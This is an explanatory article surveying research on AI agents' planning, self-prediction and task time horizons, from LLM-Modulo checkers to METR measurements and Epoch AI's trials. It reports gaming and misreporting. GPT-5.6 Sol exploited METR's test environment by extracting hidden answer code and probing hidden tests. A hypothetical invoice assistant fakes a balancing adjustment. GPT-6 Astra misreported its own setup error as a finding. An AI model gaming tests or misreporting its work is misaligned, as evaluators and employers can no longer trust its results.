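Renaming still lowers performance, but much less than it did. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, so memory may have helped it in those domains. In the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved before the renaming.

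Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, about planetary rovers, where a conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners also run on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Even so, a system that finds valid plans of several hundred steps is planning in any sense that matters to an employer. But a model's plans aren't guaranteed to work, so Corrêa and colleagues checked each one with a separate validation program before counting it.

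### A model that proposes and a checker that rejects

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made such a checker part of the agent in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Their design works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a complete plan.
2. Separate checkers test the plan. Some enforce hard rules, such as whether each step is possible, and others judge softer matters such as style.
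3. The scaffold collects the objections and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes a new plan, and the cycle repeats until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

Suppose the company's account holds €5,000 on Monday. The invoice assistant must pay €2,000 in rent by Tuesday and €3,990 to Harlow Paper by Wednesday. A customer's €3,000 will arrive on Wednesday morning. The balance must never fall below €500, and any payment over €3,000 needs approval, which the assistant must request at least a day before paying.

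| The model's plan | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Pay Harlow on Monday and the rent on Tuesday | Harlow's payment has no approval, and the balance falls to −€990 on Tuesday |
| Request approval and pay the rent on Monday; pay Harlow on Tuesday | The balance falls to −€990 on Tuesday |
| Request approval and pay the rent on Monday; pay Harlow on Wednesday, after the customer's money arrives | The balance never falls below €2,010, so the plan passes |

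This checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic, since following a plan is much easier than finding one. Every plan it passes obeys the checker's rules. But somebody had to write those rules, and they don't cover customers who pay late. If this customer usually pays late, the third plan will fail in practice.

The design also depends on the model eventually producing a good plan. With up to 15 rounds of objections from the checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of the disguised ones. A stronger model needs fewer rounds, so the checker adds less to its success rate, but it may still be worth keeping. If the assistant makes 200 payment plans a month and gets 95% right the first time, ten are wrong, and a few lines of arithmetic could catch most of those.

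### Six modules built from one model

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, had the language model do the checking as well. Their Modular Agentic Planner calls GPT-4 in six roles, each with its own instructions and up to three examples. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, the roles are as follows:

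1. The task decomposer sets an intermediate goal, such as freeing the largest disk.
2. The actor proposes moves.
3. The monitor rejects any that break the rules and tells the actor why.
4. The predictor works out the position that each remaining move leads to.
5. The evaluator estimates how many moves it would take to finish from there.
6. The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached its goal.

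The agent can repeat the middle steps to look further ahead. If the actor proposes two moves from each position, looking two moves ahead gives four positions to compare, and the agent makes the first move towards the best of them. Looking three moves ahead took more computation and didn't help significantly.

On problems with three disks, the planner solved nearly seven times as many as GPT-4 did when answering directly. It also solved some problems with four disks, where the simpler methods solved almost none, and it never proposed an illegal move on either. A version built on the smaller Llama3-70B beat GPT-4 given worked examples. But the planner only matched simpler methods on a route-finding task in which the rewards changed partway through.

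GPT-4 already had most of the necessary abilities. Earlier work had found that models would plan a route through rooms that weren't connected, yet could recognize the same route as impossible when asked about it separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version of the work published in Nature Communications in 2025, attributes the problem to poor coordination of these abilities. This is good evidence for Herd's 2023 argument that a scaffold can direct abilities the model doesn't direct well by itself.

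Reasoning training seems to have moved much of that coordination into the model. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe a reasoning model as an agent with a single module. They still recommend using several modules, partly because a person can see what each one is doing. That is a reasonable argument for a bank or a hospital, but the case for using the six modules to raise scores is now weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solves much larger versions of disguised Blocksworld, one of the hardest tests that Mondal and colleagues used. Their experiments used models without reasoning training, so the results can't show whether the modules would help Gemini.

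### Writing the rules as a program

A checker and a monitor both need to know the rules, but in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to discover them. Astra sometimes wrote programs to predict what would happen in a game. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, turned this into a fixed procedure, with Claude Opus 5 as the model:

1. The agent acts and records what happens.
2. If the result contradicts its prediction, the model decides whether it misunderstood the game or made a programming mistake.
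3. If it misunderstood, it corrects a rulebook written in plain English.
4. It rewrites a Python program to match the rulebook.
5. The scaffold replays every recorded action in the program. All 4,096 cells of every predicted screen must match what the agent saw, and the model must also judge that the code follows the rulebook.
6. The agent searches the program for a route to the goal and follows it, stopping at the first wrong prediction.

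Replay can show that a program is wrong, but a program that passes may still be wrong. If every wall so far has stood in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well. The two rules give different predictions only when a wall appears somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues use the English rulebook to make such assumptions visible, so that the model can revise them as well as the code. They also tried keeping two rival rulebooks at once, which cut the number of actions from 899 to 597 in the one game they tested.

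The agent finished all 25 public games with a perfect score, taking 7,518 actions against 17,135 for the human baselines. Zhao and colleagues point out that Opus 5 scored 59 points less in the Standard harness. The rulebook probably explains little of that difference, because Strands Agents' log-based scaffold did almost as well as the agent with the same model. When Zhao and colleagues removed the rulebook in three games but kept the program, the agent still got perfect scores and needed 677 actions instead of 617. There was only one run of each version, so the difference could be luck.

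Their test on the video game Pong shows another advantage, which is that the finished program runs quickly and cheaply. The agent learned from 9,504 frames of play, compared with 400,000 for two earlier methods that also learn a model of the game. The program then won three games 21–0 without calling the language model. Opus 5 had probably learned a great deal about Pong before the test, and the version without a program did badly partly because it received only two frames at a time and had no memory. But the program's speed and low cost don't depend on those comparisons. Once the invoice assistant has written a correct program for matching invoices to orders, it can match thousands of them at almost no cost.

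### What a stronger model makes unnecessary

Zhao and colleagues built their scaffold from the agent in Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). That agent combined a program of the game's rules, regular instructions to simplify it, and exact replay. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested how much these parts mattered. Every version of the agent could run Python at any time, but the versions differed in whether the agent had to maintain a full program of the game, and whether it also had to simplify and check that program.

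| Model and reasoning effort | Written description only | Program required | Program, simplifying and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | Not tested | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | Not tested | 98.8% |

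Requiring a program lowered the score in three of four comparisons, apparently because maintaining the program took effort away from the game. The version with checks always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens. It beat the plain description by two to 13 points, and moving to a better model usually made a bigger difference. Rodionov ran each combination once and used an updated scaffold for Sol, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

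In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found that the programs that predicted moves most accurately didn't lead to the best play. In July they tested Claude Opus 4.8 with four arrangements. It scored highest, at 88.5%, when it could call a second copy of the model, the builder, to write or repair a program. The programs in that arrangement predicted only 16% of ordinary moves correctly. When the scaffold called the builder automatically after every wrong prediction, the programs predicted 88% correctly, but the score fell to 83.1%.

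In one game, sk48, an accurate program wasn't enough. The builder worked out how the gripper and blocks moved, and its program reproduced everything the agent had observed. But the agent hadn't identified the goal. It guessed at goals from pictures on the screen, then made and carried out a long plan for each. After 314 actions it hadn't finished a single level, because a planner can only find a route to the goal it is given, and the agent's guesses were wrong.

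By November, the arrangements scored nearly the same. Lehmann and colleagues ran four newer models three times each, and every combination of model and arrangement averaged at least 98.7% on the public games, even with no program. In July, Opus 4.8 had scored about nine points lower without a program than in the best arrangement. Programs now helped only by reducing the number of actions. With them, the GPT-6.2 models took 2% to 6% fewer actions. The Claude models took 6% to 14% fewer, but only when the scaffold scheduled the repairs, which roughly tripled the cost.

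Unprompted, the GPT-6.2 models used the program and planner in every run. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never did, although they wrote some search code of their own. So the need for a separate planner has partly disappeared, because the model now writes one when it needs it or manages without. The newest models may have seen these public games in training, and harder games might again show differences between the arrangements.

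Whether the remaining savings are worth having depends on the consequences of a bad action. In a game, a wasted move only lowers the score slightly. An assistant that wires money to a supplier can't easily reverse the payment, so tripling the cost of computation to avoid one bad transfer in ten might be worthwhile.

### Predicting its own success

An agent should also know which jobs to refuse or hand to someone else. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would succeed, then let them try. A model may be overconfident on average, or it may be unable to tell the jobs it can do from those it can't. Barkan and colleagues measured the second problem with AUROC, a standard statistic that gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure.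 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In the first experiment, the models predicted their results on 1,140 short Python problems. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at separating successes from failures. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in turn, and each one it accepted paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The expected profit on a contract was 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the true chance of success. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could do half of them. A model that believes p is 0.7 expects to make 40 cents per contract on average, but if it accepts them all it makes nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier after a few failures and was accepting about half the contracts by the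 fifth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models' decisions made sense given their predictions, so the errors came mainly from the self-model.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and predicted their chance of success again after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, even though familiarity with a problem should help. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. This suggests that reasoning training did not teach models to predict their own success accurately, although it did give them much of their planning ability. However, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first two experiments had to turn private reasoning off so that models could not solve a problem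 before predicting.

People have the same weakness. Barkan and colleagues cite a study using trivia and drawings in which language models did about as well as people, or better, at telling what they knew from what they didn't.

A scaffold can fix part of the problem by tracking the assistant's past accuracy. If the invoice assistant reported 80% confidence on 100 invoices and got 50 right, the scaffold can treat its next "80%" as 50% and send more work to the finance manager. But this corrects only the average. If the assistant reports 80% for every invoice, no adjustment will show which half it will get wrong. Sonnet's improvement with the contracts was mostly limited in the same way, since it learned to accept fewer jobs but not to pick better ones. A separate check of the finished work would help more, where one exists.

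### Noticing changes inside the network

Self-monitoring could involve more than predicting results if a model could report on its own internal activity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "bread" produces in the network, added that pattern artificially, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model had to report something unusual before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. It almost never reported an injection when there was none.

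Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. But its performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question, for example by offering several concepts to choose from. The same model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. So some information about the disturbance reached the model's answers, but not reliably enough to warn of a disturbance. Self-monitoring of this kind is a poor substitute for a monitor that reads the network's activity directly, because it misses four out of five disturbances even in the best case.

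A more limited kind of self-report has already proved useful. Lehmann and colleagues invited their agents to note anything in the scaffold that got in their way. The agents reported blurry images, missing screens at the end of levels and wrong information about what a reset does. The researchers checked these notes against the records of play and decided for themselves which changes to make. They ignored requests for extra hints and fixed the faults that kept coming up.

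## Long tasks with a checkable result

In the competition puzzles, Gemini only had to write out a plan of several hundred steps. An agent doing a job also has to carry out its plan, and it can go wrong at any step. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors therefore seems to rule out long tasks for any agent that works step by step.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

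| Success on each step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

The formula also gives some reason for optimism, because an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks about ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would have this effect but would hardly show up on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this argument against the idea that larger models were bringing less and less benefit.

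But the formula assumes that the agent can never correct a mistake, whereas programmers spend much of their day correcting mistakes. Suppose an agent has a probability e of 0.01 of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a probability q of 0.1 at each later step of noticing and getting back on course. Its chance of being on course settles at q / (q + e) = 0.1 / 0.11, or about 91%, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

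Some mistakes can't be undone, such as a payment to a thief. If one mistake in ten is like this, the chance of success again falls towards zero, but it takes about 660 steps to reach 50%, compared with 69 under the simple formula. The length of task this agent can complete depends mainly on how often it makes irreversible mistakes, and much less on its overall error rate.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts they needed, leaving only simple steps such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. Accuracy on each step still fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more errors once their context window contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The simple formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and only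 tests on long tasks can show which.

### How METR measures a task's length

METR, the evaluator whose study of Anthropic helped change Patel's forecast, introduced the best-known measure in March 2025. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who are paid to work as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR relies mainly on experts' estimates.

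A task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its successes against the logarithm of task length. The curve amounts to this formula, where t is the length of the task for a person:

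P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. k measures how steeply success declines. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that k is about 0.8, the value used for the middle column below.

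| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's type of curve | Success with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

The right-hand column uses a model from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the compounding argument to time instead of steps. If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon is then about a third (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above METR's 25.

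GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and the fitted curve puts it above that prediction on long ones. Later analyses found the same pattern using a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons fit a κ of about 0.67. Ord has since concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failing declines during a task.

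That might mean that agents settle into a job or repair their mistakes, which would be good news about planning. But differences between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would fail 27% of all attempts in the first hour but only 4.5% of the surviving attempts in the ninth, because nearly all of those would be at the easier tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that success rates from a collection of different tasks cannot separate these two explanations.

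GPT-5's results suggest that its success depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely give such an agent many two-hour jobs if it knew in advance which ones the agent would reliably complete. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested could not predict their own success well enough to identify those jobs unaided.

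### From minutes to a working week

Most of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
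| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

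METR introduced the new tasks on 20 November with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original collection, and others are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, presumably at the usual 50% success rate.

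Faisal also reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is shorter than the 196 days METR found for 2019 to 2025, but close to its estimates for recent years. For models since 2023, the January revision gave 131 days, compared with 165 on the older tasks. For models since 2024, it gave 89 days, compared with 109.

Changing the tasks can therefore change the trend. On the new collection of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It prefers the new collection, which has twice as many tasks longer than eight hours.

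Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two-minute tasks turned out to be nearly as hard for AIs as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth after GPT-4 look more impressive than it was. It matters less for the growth since 2025, because difficulty rose fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes.

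The human times are another source of error. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes, even before allowing for the small number of tasks. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally barely changes the slope of the trend.

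ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they were, and progress on them would look slower than it was.

### Trouble at the upper end

The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a few results can determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure and the estimate's uncertainty interval ran from about five hours to more than a week and a half of full-time work.

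GPT-5.6 Sol created a worse problem in June 2026 by exploiting the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted work in progress designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected this behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

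| How METR counted the exploits | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. METR's normal rule may understate what Sol could do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the exploits removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the other leading models.

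Employers would face the same problem with any automatic check. If the invoice assistant is tested only on whether the accounts balance at the end of March, it could pass by inventing a €190 adjustment. A longer job gives it more opportunities to do this, and a person has to inspect more work to find the false entry.

METR has since given more weight to other evidence. In September it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR (2026) based this mainly on strong results in one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. The task is named after a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Even very strong entrants can keep improving their times in the contest, whereas a pass-or-fail task stops being informative once every good model passes it.

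A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to work that needs high reliability. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and its risk of failure is constant, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes. If its success curve is as shallow as GPT-5's, the 99% horizon would be under nine minutes. These are only illustrations, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

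### What the tasks leave out

METR designed the original tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. This makes the comparison between AI and people fair, but it removes much of what makes office work difficult. The people timed for comparison start each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do an experienced employee's day of work.

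Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A colleague might refuse to use a program that passes every test. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that horizons grew similarly fast in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

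Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own work. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on a general index of benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

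The direction of this result is believable because it agrees with METR's own findings on messy work. The size is less certain, partly because the METR side of the comparison is an extrapolation. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80%, however short the tasks are.

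### Planning when someone else sets the goal

Even with these reservations, the results are strong evidence against the simple argument from compounding errors. A language model that could not revise its plan would fail at a debugging job in which every fix exposes another fault. Horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week, and even if the newest figure is three times too high, they still exceed a full working day.

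Most of this growth seems to have come from the models. For much of its testing, including its tests of Sol, METR used a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. When METR moved its tests to different software in January, three models' horizons on the new tasks barely changed; o3's went from 116 to 119 minutes. That comparison didn't test a better memory or a separate planner, so these might still help. But METR's results do show that an agent can plan for many hours on a computer without LeCun's separate modules, at least where it can test its work as it goes.

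The same results provide little evidence about learning on the job. METR chose tasks that a newcomer can do, which removes the advantage that Patel's video editor gained from six months with one client. An agent with a good working memory can complete a 40-hour task and then forget everything about it.

They provide even less evidence about choosing goals. An agent on a long programming task sets itself intermediate goals, such as finding out why a test fails, but it can judge them by whether they bring it closer to a result someone else has specified. METR's instructions normally rule out failures like Opus 4.8's in the game sk48, where the agent never identified the goal. Models did much worse on the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in November. For the invoice assistant, reconciling every payment in March with the bank's records would be a long task of the kind METR measures.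 Deciding whether the company should keep buying from Harlow Paper would take a good manager less time, but no program could check the answer.

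## Choosing goals and carrying them through in open-ended work

Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice assistant to "sort out our paper supply". No program could score the result, and the assistant has to decide things that METR's instructions normally specify. It needs four abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

| Ability | What the invoice assistant would do |
|---|---|
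| Inferring the goal someone has in mind | Work out that the manager is tired of late deliveries and would pay a little more to end them |
| Choosing sub-goals | Count Harlow's late deliveries, get two quotes, plan the switch |
| Deciding what is worth doing | Point out that customers owe the company €60,000, which matters more than paper |
| Dropping a goal that is failing | Give up on a new supplier that has twice failed to send its quote |

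Agents have made good progress on the first two. Strong models now infer the goals of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and finishing a week-long programming task requires choosing many sub-goals. The other two are harder to test because somebody has to judge whether the agent chose well, which may not be clear for months.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs of a weakness in open-ended work. It drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did markedly worse when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do. At the time, they could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take a person weeks.

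In November, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement in their tests of AI models. One was to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

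Faisal adds that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated every model "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs were useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use. Either way, the models improved a lot in a year.

The evaluation-design result is informative but hard to weigh. METR's staff are the right people to judge what METR would use, but they know which ideas METR has already tried, and a model may not. Neither news account gives the number of designs or graders, or the result for human designers. If the staff would accept one in 20 designs from capable outside researchers, an equally good AI would still have a 36% chance of having all 20 of its designs rejected. The philosophical task is better evidence in this respect because it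 has a human comparison, although scoring an argument is only a small part of deciding what to do.

METR acknowledges that it has few judgement tasks, which makes the rate of progress hard to predict. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

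### What OpenAI found in its own work

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the company met its target without relying on the system to choose goals and carry them through in open-ended work.

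A follow-up appeared on 18 November, two days before METR's report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes the performance of the company's agents as uneven. Faisal reports that the models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model.

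METR estimates that Astra can complete tasks of about 40 hours with a 50% success rate, which is more than ten times the length of those research tasks. The difference is even larger at an 80% success rate. Faisal reports Naam's estimates that agents reach this rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

OpenAI's two figures show a smaller drop in success on longer tasks than expected. If an agent ran a constant risk of failure and succeeded at 80% of 16-minute tasks, it would finish only about 8% of three-hour tasks, but the actual figure for tasks of two to four hours was 46%. Even the shallower curve that METR fitted to GPT-5 would give about 37%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of work, but they suggest that agents often fail short requests for reasons unrelated to length. For example, an agent that handles a clear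 three-hour request can still fail a ten-minute one that depends on last week's meeting.

Public benchmarks leave out most requests of that sort. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that most public benchmarks use clear-cut, self-contained tasks like METR's original ones. Naam calls this a selection bias, since tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut work.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

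Epoch AI's staff gave six models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. Unlike METR's original tasks, these require the model to gather context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading lists. Meeting every item would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

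An employee who met 65% of the requirements would have to redo the work, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would produce fully acceptable work about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% it would succeed about once in 50 attempts, and it would need nearly 97% on each requirement to succeed half the time. These odds are only illustrative, because real requirements differ in difficulty and tend to fail together, but they show that the average can rise a long way while people still need to check the work.

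GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgement in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had all the information it needed to spot the mistake, and an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first.

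In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

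No model passed any task, but Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it removes every task that a model masters, the rest will always look unautomated, so the averages are more informative. Fable gained 17 points in one release, if the October and November tasks were similar enough to compare, while Astra gained nothing.

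Hong found that models doing the research tasks repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem for Herd's argument that a scaffold can improve results by having the model check itself. A scaffold could ask for ten research plans, but that helps little if the model can't tell which is best, and the model may even reject a good suggestion from a person.

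### Research papers, shops and freelance jobs

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) summarises a preprint about a longer trial, in which agents each had six days and $3,000 to work as independent researchers. The agents could review literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of feedback from reviewers, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". Rejection alone proves little, because leading machine-learning conferences turn down most submissions, but the agents' failure to drop weak hypotheses and use feedback well is more worrying.

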